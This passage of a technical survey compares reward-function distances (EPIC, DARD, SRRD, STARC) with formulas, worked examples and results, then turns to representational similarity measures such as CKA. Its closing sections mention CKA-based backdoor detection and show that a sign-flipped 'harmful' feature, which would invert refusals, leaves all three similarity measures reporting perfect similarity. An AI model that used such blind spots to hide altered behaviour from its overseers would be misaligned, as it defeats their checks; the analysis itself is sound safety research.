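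Poor coverage can also make similar rewards appear far apart. When Gleave and colleagues confined the random movement to a tiny square that excluded the goal, the regression reward's distance from the true reward rose from 35.8 to 705. The worse of the two AIRL rewards scored 713 in that square. The true reward hardly varies inside the square, so small errors in the learned reward presumably dominate the correlation.

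### The regret bound

EPIC comes with a guarantee. Let π_A and π_B be the best policies for the reward functions R_A and R_B. Gleave and colleagues prove that following π_B instead of π_A loses, by the standard of R_A, at most

16 K ‖R_A‖₂ · D(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R_A‖₂ is the typical (root-mean-square) size of the rewards in R_A, and K depends on the coverage. If either policy takes some step with probability p at any time, the coverage distribution must give that step a probability of at least p/K. The bound holds in any environment that meets this condition, including ones that nobody has tested.

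The bound is loose, however. In the two-state example, sampling the four steps equally gives K = 4, because the best policy eventually takes the step from y to y every time. The rewards have a typical size of 0.71 and γ is 0.9, so the bound is about 450 times the distance. No policy can lose more than 10 in this example, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.02. The bound gets looser in larger environments. Uniform coverage always satisfies the condition, but K may then be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is 40,000 for 100 states and four actions.

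The bound is also consistent with Mirage. The best policy for Mirage heads for the false goal, where the expert almost never goes, so K is so large under expert coverage that even a distance of 0.00005 guarantees nothing. But a developer can't work out K without knowing where both best policies go, and EPIC was meant to avoid having to find those policies. Gleave and colleagues sensibly recommend broad coverage of plausible situations, but the developer still has to judge what is plausible.

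Nor is there a guarantee in the other direction. If every action leads to a random state, all policies earn the same and regret is zero, however far apart the reward functions are. Gleave and colleagues conclude that no reward distance can put a lower limit on regret in arbitrary environments. (STARC gives such a limit for a fixed environment, which neither EPIC nor DARD does.)

### Steps that cannot happen

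EPIC's formula averages over random pairs of states, but in most environments an agent can't get from one random state to another in a single step. A wrong reward for one impossible step has little effect. With 100 equally likely states and four equally likely actions, a formula that Gleave and colleagues prove limits the shift in the canonicalisation to about 0.25% of the error. But a learned reward function may be wrong about nearly all the impossible steps. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The training data contains nothing like this, so the reward model's output for that step is arbitrary.

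Their alternative is the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD. It uses a model of the environment to draw states that can actually follow:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ now follows s, and S″ follows s′. The potentials still cancel, because the potentials of S′ and S″ each appear twice with opposite signs. Only the last term may involve impossible steps, from a neighbour of s to a neighbour of s′, and at least those states are close together. The Pearson distance then works as before.

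Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on the bouncing-balls task and on Reacher, in which a robot arm has to touch a target. One of their reward functions equals the shaped true reward on every possible step and returns random noise on impossible ones. The table shows each reward function's distance from the true reward under random coverage.

| Reward function | Balls: EPIC × 1000 | DARD × 1000 | Return | Reacher: EPIC × 1000 | DARD × 1000 | Return |
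|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on impossible steps | 642 | 0 | 12.2 | 529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 690 | 28.4 | 12.0 | 182 | 49.7 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 697 | 110 | 10.8 | 165 | 63.5 | 32.8 |

EPIC wrongly places the regression rewards far from the true reward, although they led to returns about as high as the true reward's (9.61 and 82.4) or higher. In Reacher, it also ranks the two learned rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranks them correctly in both tasks, but its distances of 49.7 and 63.5 differ much less than the corresponding returns of 82.3 and 32.8. To confirm the cause, Wulfe and colleagues trained another regression model on randomly paired states, the kind of step that EPIC samples. Its EPIC distance in the bouncing-balls task was 14.4, compared with 690 for the original regression model.

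Unlike EPIC, DARD assumes that the environment will work the same way after deployment. It gives a distance of 0 between two reward functions that differ only by noise on impossible steps, which is correct if the agent will only ever meet the same physics. But if an impossible step later becomes possible, say because the robot gets a new motor, the noise becomes part of what the agent pursues. Wulfe and colleagues accept that one could justifiably call the two functions different.

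DARD works badly when all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward, as in PointMaze, because subtracting the neighbours' average then leaves mostly noise. It also needs a good model of the environment. In Reacher, under expert coverage, using a learned model lowered the distance of the regression reward from 184 to 143, because the reward functions were very sensitive to small errors in the predicted states. This error is dangerous because it makes reward functions look more alike than they are.

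### When most steps are missing from the data

Both distances also assume that we can look up the reward for any step the formula uses. We can't do that if we have only a log of past behaviour. Nyanhongo and colleagues point out that a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable steps between states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can take fewer than 400 of them. If we leave the missing rewards out of the averages, some of the shaping remains.

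They demonstrate this on eight states whose rewards are all 1 apart from random shaping, so the canonicalised reward should be the same every time. Over 1,000 random choices of potentials, the standard deviation of EPIC's result was 0 when the sample included every step, 2.84 when about a third of the steps were missing, and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) of Nyanhongo and colleagues adds four terms to the canonicalisation:

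C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

Here S₁ follows s′ and S₂ follows s, S₃ is any state in the sample from which a step starts, S₄ follows S₃, S₅ follows S₁, and S₆ follows S₂. The first three averages serve the same purpose as in EPIC but don't require the states to share one distribution, so they leave behind some potential from each of S₁ to S₄. Each of the four new terms starts from one of these states and cancels its remaining potential. The new terms end in S₅ or S₆, each of which appears twice with opposite signs, so their potentials cancel. Most of the averages now use steps that the agent's own movement produces, so the log is likely to contain them. With 1,000 samples in each of the estimate's two batches, SRRD and DARD need on the order of a billion operations, while EPIC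 needs about a million.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the shaping left over after canonicalisation, relative to the largest value the canonicalised reward could have. The bounds are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward. The experiments are better evidence than these bounds, because the proof assumes that steps which follow the agent's movement are almost never missing, and because the comparison favours SRRD. The largest possible value grows with the number of terms in the formula, and SRRD has eight terms while the others have four.

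In one experiment, Nyanhongo and colleagues separately sampled a reward function and a shaped version of it on a 20-by-20 grid, then checked how close to 0 the distance between them came. SRRD approached 0 with far fewer samples than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could only move to neighbouring cells, coverage stayed below 10% however long it moved, and EPIC did almost as badly as a plain correlation without canonicalisation.

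Another experiment used the distances to identify agents. The researchers computed several reward functions for each agent from different sets of its behaviour, then assigned each unlabelled reward function to the agent whose known reward functions were nearest. They did this in seven domains, including the game StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward function in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. On the grid with hand-written, randomly shaped rewards, accuracy was 75.8% with SRRD, 69.3% with EPIC and 70.0% with DARD. The largest gain over EPIC was in a simulated drone battle, from 63.7% to 78.3%, but the median gain was little more than 2 percentage points. The experiment doesn't test whether training on a reward function would be safe, which is a harder question than which agent it came from.

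### Rewards from language models

In 2025 and 2026 researchers applied EPIC to rewards from language models and related models, mostly in robotics. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with vision-language models that reward an agent according to how well a camera image matches a written goal. They fine-tuned the models to respect simple facts about each task, such as that a pole leaning left is as good as one leaning right. The EPIC distance from the true reward fell in all four tasks, from 0.43 to 0.28 in the best case and from 0.34 to 0.31 in the worst, and agents learned faster. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) uses a version of EPIC to learn rewards that depend only on what a robot sees.

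*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems where a language model writes reward code, trains a robot policy on it and revises the code based on the outcome. On ten robot-arm tasks, the code's distance from the benchmark's own reward was about 0.2 to 0.3, against 0.65 for random rewards. But over five rounds of revision, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. Distance also did not predict which rewards trained the best policies, with correlations of −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on a set of simulated movement tasks.

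This result need not contradict the PointMaze results, because the two studies compared different things. PointMaze had a wide gap between good and bad rewards, while here nearly all the rewards were fairly good and may have differed mainly in how quickly an agent could learn from them. Shaping affects learning speed, and EPIC ignores shaping. The sampled steps also came only from competent policies, as in the expert coverage that missed Mirage, so they would provide little evidence of what a reward encourages elsewhere. A benchmark's reward is also an imperfect standard. In one of the paper's other tasks, a robot scored well on the benchmark's reward for scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

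No published work appears to use EPIC, DARD or SRRD to compare reward models that score text. Nyanhongo and colleagues mention language models only as a direction for future work. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends reward distances when data with true rewards are available, but they seldom are for open-ended text. Researchers tend to compare text reward models by their rankings instead. For example, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) counts how often two models rank a pair of answers to the same prompt differently.

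EPIC would work poorly on text if applied literally. It averages rewards over randomly paired states and actions, so it would include a reward model's score for a cake recipe given as the answer to a legal question. That score means as little as the reward for an impossible transition, such as a robot teleporting. DARD also chooses actions independently of the state, so it would have the same problem.

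The idea behind EPIC carries over more easily than its formula to reward models that score only complete answers. For these models, an episode is a single step from the prompt to the end, so potential shaping can only add a constant for each prompt. To remove it, a developer could subtract each prompt's average score over answers written for that prompt, and then take the Pearson distance. Suppose one reward model scores two answers to a first prompt 1 and 0, and two answers to a second prompt 1 and 0, while another model scores them 5 and 4, then −3 and −4. The distance between the raw scores is 0.66, nearly as large as for unrelated scores, although the models agree on which answer to each prompt is better and by how much. After the subtraction, the distance is 0. Unlike a count of disagreements, this distance would reflect how strongly each model prefers one answer to another, but it would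 depend just as much as that count on which prompts and answers the developer included.

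## Reward distances tied to one environment

EPIC ignores scaling and potential shaping because both are harmless in every environment. When the environment is fixed, a third kind of change is also harmless, and a distance that ignores all three can track regret more closely. But it may miss a difference that appears only when the environment changes.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. Action a leads to "win" or "lose" with equal chance, and action c always gives a reward of 0.5. The reward function R_win gives 1 for winning and −1 for losing, while R_lose gives −1 for winning and 1 for losing. Action a is worth 0 on average under both functions, so every policy has the same expected reward under both, and an agent trained on either will choose c. If half of the sampled steps are c and the rest are wins and losses in equal number, the Pearson distance that EPIC uses is 0.94 for this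 pair, close to the maximum of 1. That distance is misleading if the odds are fixed, but not if they can change, because the two functions could then favor different actions.

### S′-redistribution

The change from R_win to R_lose is an *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action and leaves the action's expected reward as it was. Let τ(s, a) be the probabilities of the next state S′ after action a in state s. Two reward functions differ by S′-redistribution under τ if, for every s and a,

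E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)].

Steps that can't happen have probability 0, so the definition allows any reward for them. The noise on impossible steps that distorted EPIC's results in the bouncing-balls task is therefore also an S′-redistribution.

Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in a given environment, two reward functions put all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. The shaping must use the environment's discount rate, and the redistribution must use its transition probabilities. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

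So a distance for one environment should ignore these three changes and nothing else, if its purpose is to compare policy orderings. (Preserving only the best policies would allow many more changes, because the reward function could then rank the other policies in any order.)

### How a STARC distance works

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that do this. Skalse and colleagues build each one from three parts:

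- A *canonicalisation function* c removes shaping and S′-redistribution. It must be linear, it may change a reward function only in these two ways, and it must give two reward functions the same result exactly when they differ only in these ways.
- A *norm* n measures the size of the canonicalised reward. Dividing by it removes the scale. If all policies earn the same, the canonicalised reward is zero everywhere and stays zero.
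- A *metric* m measures the distance between the two standardised rewards. Any norm of their difference will do.

The easiest canonicalisation function to compute is value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. It uses the value V^π(s), which is the discounted return that some fixed policy π earns on average from state s. The policy needn't be a good one, and random actions are fine. The formula is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)],

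where the average is over the next state S′ under τ(s, a). This average removes S′-redistribution, because only the expected reward of each action survives it. The value terms remove shaping. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers the value of every state s by Φ(s), so subtracting V^π(s) restores the Φ(s) that shaping took away, and adding γV^π(S′) cancels the γΦ(S′) that shaping added.

In the win-or-lose example, a policy that picks a or c at random gets an average reward of 0.25. For both reward functions, VAL therefore gives 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 to a and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 to c, so the STARC distance between the two functions is 0. VAL can agree with EPIC when each action has only one possible outcome. For the two states x and y from the previous section, where entering y gives a reward of 1, the random policy has a value of 5 from either state. VAL then gives the step from x to y a reward of 1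 − 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 0.5, as EPIC's canonicalisation does.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a different canonicalisation that picks the smallest reward function in the equivalence class, measured by the square root of the sum of squared rewards. They also halve the final distance so it runs from 0 to 1. This version is convenient for proofs and gives tighter regret bounds, but it takes a lot of computation, whereas a developer can compute VAL just by sampling steps from the environment and training a network to estimate V^π.

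STARC also has a geometric interpretation. With 32 states and 4 actions, a reward function is a list of 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 numbers, or a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Each policy corresponds to a point in the same space, whose coordinates count how often the policy takes each step, with later steps discounted. The policy's expected return is the dot product of its point and the reward function. The points for all policies form a flat-sided solid that extends in only 32 × 3 = 96 dimensions. Any part of a reward function that is perpendicular to this solid adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it can't affect how the policies rank. Shaping and S′-redistribution change only this part.

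We can project two reward functions onto the 96 dimensions that matter and measure the angle between the projections. Every STARC distance matches this angle up to constant factors. The two functions order all policies identically if the angle is 0 and in reverse if it is 180 degrees. The user and the agent who ranked states A, B and C differently had rewards of (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), which project to (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0). The angle between these projections is 60 degrees, and the distance is 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1.

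The win-or-lose example needs only three coordinates, one for choosing *a* and winning, one for choosing *a* and losing, and one for choosing *c*. An agent that chooses *a* with probability q has coordinates (q/2, q/2, 1 − q), so all the policies lie on a line with direction (½, ½, −1). The difference between R_win = (1, −1, 0.5) and R_lose = (−1, 1, 0.5) is (2, −2, 0). Its dot product with the direction of the line is 1 − 1 = 0, so the two functions differ only in a direction in which changing the policy cannot move the agent's coordinates.

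### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues judge a distance by the stricter kind of regret that the first section described. Suppose somebody optimises R₂ and moves from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that R₂ scores at least as high. The worst-case regret W is the most that such a move can lose according to R₁, as a share of the whole range that R₁ allows:

W = max [J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂)] / (max J₁ − min J₁), over all pairs with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁).

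For the user and the agent with the three states, W is 0.75. The agent's reward function gives 1 point both to "A or B with equal chance" and to "always C". Under the user's reward function, moving from one to the other loses 1.5 of a possible 2 points.

Skalse and colleagues call a distance d *sound* if there is a constant U such that W ≤ U · d for all pairs of reward functions. A small distance then guarantees low regret, so the distance can't miss a difference that matters in this environment. They call d *complete* if there is a constant L above 0 such that W ≥ L · d, which means that a large distance always comes with real regret and is never a false alarm. (Completeness also requires a distance of 0 between any two reward functions under which all policies earn the same.)

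Every STARC distance is provably both sound and complete. The soundness proof shows that if the standardised versions of R₁ and R₂ are close, the gap between any policy's returns under the two is small. Switching to a policy that does at least as well under R₂ can then lower the return under R₁ by at most twice that gap. The completeness proof is geometric. The solid of policies contains a small ball within the dimensions that matter, and on opposite sides of this ball there are two policies with equal returns under R₂. Their returns under R₁ differ by an amount that grows with the angle between the two reward functions.

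DARD, the distance that uses a model of the environment to avoid impossible steps, isn't complete. Skalse and colleagues consider three states that the agent visits in a fixed loop whatever it does. They compare two reward functions that are 0 on every possible step but differ on impossible ones. The agent's choices can't affect its reward under either function, yet the DARD distance between them is above 0, because the last term of DARD's formula can still include impossible steps.

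The definitions imply that all sound and complete distances are equivalent up to constants. If d and d′ are both sound and complete, then L · d ≤ W ≤ U′ · d′, so d is at most U′/L times d′. Swapping d and d′ gives a similar bound in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues infer that nobody should expect to improve on STARC significantly. That seems too strong, because the constants depend on the environment and can be large. For example, a distance could be sound with U = 1,000. Two distances that differ by factors of up to 1,000 may disagree about which of two learned reward functions is closer to the true one.

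### How closely the distances follow regret

Skalse and colleagues compared the distances in 192 random environments, each with 32 states and 4 actions. In each environment they drew 16 pairs of random reward functions and moved from one member of the pair towards the other in 16 steps, which gave close pairs as well as distant ones. For each of the 49,152 pairs, they found the best policy for each reward function and calculated how much it lost under the other, as a share of the achievable range. They then correlated the average of the two losses, called the regret, with more than 200 distances made by combining different canonicalisations, norms and metrics.

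The table gives the correlations for distances that include the normalisation step. The first column of figures uses the ordinary straight-line norm for both size and distance, as EPIC and DARD do.

| Canonicalisation | Straight-line norm | Best choice of norms | Worst choice of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
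| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

With the straight-line norm, STARC accounts for about 73% of the variation in regret and EPIC for about 61%. Nyanhongo and colleagues call STARC's advantage marginal, which seems a little harsh, although the choice of norm clearly matters about as much as the canonicalisation. Of the 36 STARC distances tested, 15 correlated less with regret than the original EPIC did. All 36 are equivalent up to constants, so this is good evidence that the constants matter. STARC mainly protects against a bad choice, since none of its versions had a correlation below 0.707.

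The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a distance that removes shaping but not S′-redistribution. It weights each step by its probability, so impossible steps drop out. This suggests that much of EPIC's trouble here comes from impossible steps, rather than from reward that moves between possible outcomes. In environments built by Skalse and colleagues' recipe, only about 5 of the 32 states can follow a typical action, so roughly 84% of the steps that EPIC averages over can't happen, and their rewards are random numbers. Learned reward functions will vary in how they behave on such steps.

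The experiment also measured regret in the same environment used to calculate STARC and DARD. EPIC was designed to work under other dynamics too, and this experiment couldn't show whether it does.

In a second test, on the Reacher robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the STARC distance between the true reward and each of four others. Exactly opposite rewards are 2 apart by this measure.

| Reward function | Estimated distance from the true reward |
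|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| True reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 |

The ranking is as expected, but the true distance for the shaped reward is 0. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimate is too high because it adds up absolute values, so all noise counts as distance. That doesn't explain why the reversed reward's distance came out below its true value of 2. Both estimates are off in the direction of 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. A likely cause is that the networks estimating V^π make separate errors for each reward function, which makes any two functions look less related than they are, whether they agree or disagree. The estimates could still rank several learned rewards, but a developer couldn't conclude from a distance of 0.9 that anything was wrong.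 It would help to first measure the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, and use the result as the zero point.

### When the odds change

Suppose that a starts winning 90% of the time instead of 50%. Under R_win it is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so an agent trained on R_win switches to a. Under R_lose it is worth −0.8, so an agent trained on R_lose keeps choosing c. Measured by R_lose, the first agent's switch turns a gain of 0.5 into an expected loss of 0.8.

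Neither reward function has changed, but the STARC distance between them jumps from 0 to its maximum. It is 0 whenever the chance of winning is between 25% and 75%, because both functions then favour c. With only two actions, there are no intermediate distances here, but more actions would make the change more gradual. If a developer had compared the two functions at even odds and then deployed the agent where the chance of winning was 90%, STARC's score of 0 would have missed the largest difference it can measure.

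In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen in any environment where outcomes change. Let τ₁ be the transition probabilities in training and τ₂ those in deployment. For any reward function R₁, and any choice of expected rewards for the actions whose outcomes have changed, there is a reward function R₂ that differs from R₁ only by S′-redistribution under τ₁ and has exactly the chosen expected rewards under τ₂. A STARC distance computed with τ₁ is 0 between R₁ and R₂, so that distance alone guarantees nothing about those actions in deployment.

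The proof requires solving two equations for each action. In the example, let x be the reward for winning and y the reward for losing. Keeping the training value at 0 requires 0.5x + 0.5y = 0, and a deployment value of 8 requires 0.9x + 0.1y = 8. The solution is x = 10 and y = −10. Two such equations always have a solution, because two different lists of probabilities can't be multiples of each other.

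However, exploiting a small change in the odds takes much larger rewards. If a wins 51% of the time in deployment, a value of 8 requires x = 400. If all rewards were between −1 and 1, no redistribution could move the value of a more than 0.02 from zero at those odds. So the theorem is most worrying when the dynamics change a lot, when rewards have no known limits, or when a step that was impossible in training becomes possible.

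The same ambiguity affects reward functions that researchers infer from behaviour. Many inference methods assume that an agent chooses actions according to their expected long-run value, which S′-redistribution never changes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a method that ignores S′-redistribution and assumes the wrong transition probabilities can infer a reward function with the wrong best policies, whichever environment we use to judge them. Two systems with the same values could therefore seem to have different ones because the researcher was wrong about what their actions would lead to.

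Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 4.2, on deployment, relies on reward functions that depend on the next state. If rewards can depend only on the current state and action, S′-redistribution cannot change them, but STARC still has the same problem. In the example, the agent could receive its 1 or −1 one step later, for being in the "win" or "lose" state. Both reward functions would then depend only on the current state. They would still order all policies identically at even odds, so their STARC distance would still be 0, and they would still order policies differently at 90%. This is because shaping can move the reward to the moment of arrival, S′-redistribution can reverse it there, and shaping can move it back. Restricting the form of the reward function therefore rules out the single step that the theorem uses, but doesn't make a policy ordering from one environment valid in another.

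### Whether a distance should depend on the environment

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC for developers who don't yet know the deployment environment. They deliberately include steps in the comparison that are impossible in training, because a different environment may make them possible. With good coverage, their upper bound on regret still holds under new dynamics. They accept that EPIC lacks a lower bound, because a distance can have one, and so be complete, only when the environment is fixed.

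Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC can assign a large distance to two reward functions that always rank policies the same way. Suppose there are two states, x and y, and a button in x. One function gives a reward of 1 for pressing the button if the agent then stays in x and 0.1 if it moves to y. The other gives 0.1 for staying and 1 for moving, and neither rewards anything else. Whatever the transition probabilities, both give higher returns for pressing the button in x earlier and more often, so they rank all policies identically in every environment. But with two actions, a discount rate of 0.9 and all steps sampled equally, their EPIC distance is about 0.70, almost the same as for unrelated rewards.

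This doesn't contradict the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. They proved that any change other than scaling and shaping alters the best policy for some reward function, but it may not alter the best policy for others. The objection is strong because no knowledge of the environment could justify a distance of 0.70, so EPIC fails here even by its own designers' standard.

Their other objection is that EPIC isn't sound. The regret bound that Gleave and colleagues prove is relative to the size of the rewards, but an agent may be able to influence only a tiny part of the reward. Suppose two reward functions both give 100 for winning and −100 for losing, but one gives 0.5 for c and the other gives −0.5. If a is equally likely to win or lose, it is worth 0 under both, so they favour different actions, and optimising the wrong one loses everything at stake in the choice. Yet with the same sampling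 as before, the Pearson distance is only 0.0035, because the large rewards for winning and losing dominate the correlation.

Which measure is more useful depends on what the developer wants to know. At exactly even odds, STARC correctly rates the two reward functions as opposites. But they favour different actions only if the chance of winning is between 49.75% and 50.25%. Outside that range, EPIC's result, that they are nearly identical, is more useful. The reverse happens with R_win and R_lose, where STARC shows no difference at even odds and EPIC correctly shows one that may appear elsewhere.

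Skalse and colleagues don't think depending on the environment is a serious limitation. If the deployment environment differs from the training environment, they say, we can compute the distance with the deployment environment's transition probabilities. We don't need to know these probabilities, because VAL only requires samples. They also describe distances that don't use the dynamics at all, but these have the same weaker guarantees as EPIC.

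This reply works well for a robot in a factory, where engineers can record what happens after each action before they install a new reward function. It is less convincing when the samples have to come from a simulator or a test site, because the developer has to trust that the real probabilities are the same. It is weaker still when the next state depends on people or other agents, who may change their behaviour in response to the system. Skalse and colleagues leave environments with several agents to future work. A developer who is unsure about the dynamics could compute the distance in several plausible environments and take the largest value. For R_win and R_lose, this would reveal the difference if the developer checked 50% and 90%, but not if they checked only 40%, 50% and 60%.

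*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) includes the intended environment in the calculation from the start. Lazzati and Metelli criticise the earlier work on invariances for showing only whether the remaining candidates for the true reward function are equivalent, and not how much harm a wrong choice could do. In their framework, the developer specifies how the reward function will be used, for instance to plan in an environment with new transition probabilities. The developer then chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all reward functions that fit the data.

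Suppose a researcher has watched an agent choose c at even odds and knows that its reward function is either R_win or R_lose. The researcher must now choose a policy for an environment where a wins 90% of the time. Always choosing c loses 0.3 if R_win is the true reward function, and always choosing a loses 1.3 if R_lose is. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss chooses a about 19% of the time and loses about 0.24 under either reward function. At even odds, the researcher could always choose c and lose nothing.

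## Similarity of internal representations

The distances in the last two sections need reward functions, and a chatbot usually has none that anyone can look up. But a developer with access to the model can record its activations, the numbers that its neurons produce as it processes an input. Measures of representational similarity score how alike the activations of two networks are on the same inputs, using one layer from each. Researchers mostly use these measures to study how networks learn, but some use them for safety. *Lie Detector* (2025), for example, compares models with centered kernel alignment (CKA), one of these measures, to look for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

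We can write the first network's activations as a table X, with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each neuron. Y is the corresponding table for the second network, which may have a different number of neurons. The measures below usually start by subtracting each column's mean, so they ignore any constant that a network adds to a neuron's activation on every input.

### A ladder of invariances

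Measures differ in what else they ignore. From the strictest to the most permissive, the main options are:

- *Permutation*, which puts the neurons in a different order.
- *Orthogonal transformation*, which rotates or reflects the activation space. It can mix neurons, but it preserves the distance between any two inputs. Permutation is a special case.
- *Uniform scaling*, which multiplies all activations by the same positive number. Measures usually combine this with orthogonal transformation.
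- *Invertible linear map*, which may also stretch some directions more than others, provided that another linear map can undo it.

| Measure | How it works | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation Procrustes | Reorders one network's neurons to fit the other's as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance | Permutation |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Does the same with rotations and reflections | Orthogonal transformation |
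| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | Tabulates how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, then compares the two tables | Depends on how it measures the similarity of inputs |
| Linear CKA | Does the same with dot products, and takes the cosine between the tables | Orthogonal transformation and uniform scaling |
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | Finds the weighted sums of neurons that correlate best across the networks, then averages the correlations | Any invertible linear map |

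Procrustes distances also ignore uniform scaling if we first scale both tables to the same total size, as Ding and colleagues do. RSA comes from neuroscience, where it may compare a brain with a network. *ReSi* (2024) notes that RSA often measures the similarity of two inputs by correlating their activations across neurons. This version ignores permutation but not rotation, because it subtracts each input's mean over the neurons, and a rotation changes this mean.

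Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing networks. In its linear form it is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX multiplies the activations of one neuron from each network and adds up the products over all inputs, so it is large when the two neurons vary together. The numerator also equals the sum of the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which contain the dot products between inputs. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity of those two tables. Rotation leaves dot products unchanged, so it can't affect the score.

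### The case for stopping at rotation

There is a good argument for ignoring every invertible linear map, as CCA does. If the next layer multiplies the activations X by weights W, we can replace X by XA and W by A⁻¹W for any invertible A. The product is still XW, so the network's output doesn't change.

Kornblith and colleagues give several reasons why a similarity measure should not ignore all invertible linear maps. The most practical is a theorem about layers with at least as many neurons as there are inputs. If the activations for different inputs are linearly independent, an invertible linear map can turn any such arrangement of the inputs into any other, so a measure that ignores these maps must give every pair of networks the same score. With such a measure, comparing layers of 4,096 neurons on 1,000 prompts would be uninformative.

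Their other reasons concern training. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most, so stretching some directions changes what a network learns, but rotating them doesn't if the random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Networks trained from different random starts also tend to agree on their directions of largest variation, and a measure that ignores stretching misses this agreement. Ignoring uniform scaling is harmless by the same standard. But a measure that ignored both rotation and a separate rescaling of each neuron would ignore all invertible linear maps, because any such map is a rotation, a rescaling and another rotation.

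To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starts. For each layer of one copy they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer in the same position. CKA found it 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and two versions of CCA 1.4% and 10.6%. (On transformers, the design behind today's language models, all the measures did reasonably well.)

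The test shows that CKA detects what training reproduces from one run to the next, which is different from predicting what a network will do. A change from X to XA is harmless only if the next layer changes to match, and a measure computed only from X and Y can't show whether the next layer has changed.

### Two features and three changes

The table compares a hypothetical layer with three altered versions. The original layer has two uncorrelated features. One represents the topic of a request and has a variance of 100, and the other represents whether the request is harmful and has a variance of 1. The next layer triggers a refusal whenever the harmfulness feature is above 0. The Procrustes distances are squared and range from 0 to 2.

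| Change to the "harmful" feature | CKA | CCA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip its sign | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Delete it | 0.99995 | 1 or 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Amplify it tenfold | 0.71 | 1 | 0.45 |

For the last row, dividing every sum by the number of inputs gives

CKA = (100² + 10²) / (√(100² + 1²) · √(100² + 100²)) = 10,100 / 14,143 = 0.71.

Flipping the sign is a reflection, so all three measures are exactly invariant to it. If the next layer stays the same, the altered network refuses the harmless requests and accepts the harmful ones, but all three measures still give a perfect similarity score, whichever prompts are used.

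CKA has low sensitivity to the deletion of "harmful" because it weights each feature in proportion to the square of its variance, which gives "harmful" a ten-thousandth of the weight of "topic". The result for CCA depends on whether the average covers only the remaining feature or also counts the missing one as a correlation of 0. The squared Procrustes distance is also small, but as a share of its range it is about a hundred times as large as the change in CKA.

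If the next layer divides the amplified feature by ten, the network behaves exactly as before, so the drop to 0.71 is a false alarm and CCA gives the right answer. If the next layer doesn't compensate, the amplified feature may have too much influence on whatever else the layer computes, and CCA doesn't detect the difference.

Better prompts can help CKA detect a deleted feature. Suppose the feature is 10 on harmful requests and 0 on all others. Its variance is about 1 if 1% of the prompts are harmful, but 25 if half are. In the second case, deleting the feature lowers CKA to 0.97, assuming the variance of the topic feature stays the same. A developer who cares about harmful requests should therefore include many of them, but most readers would still find 0.97 reassuring.

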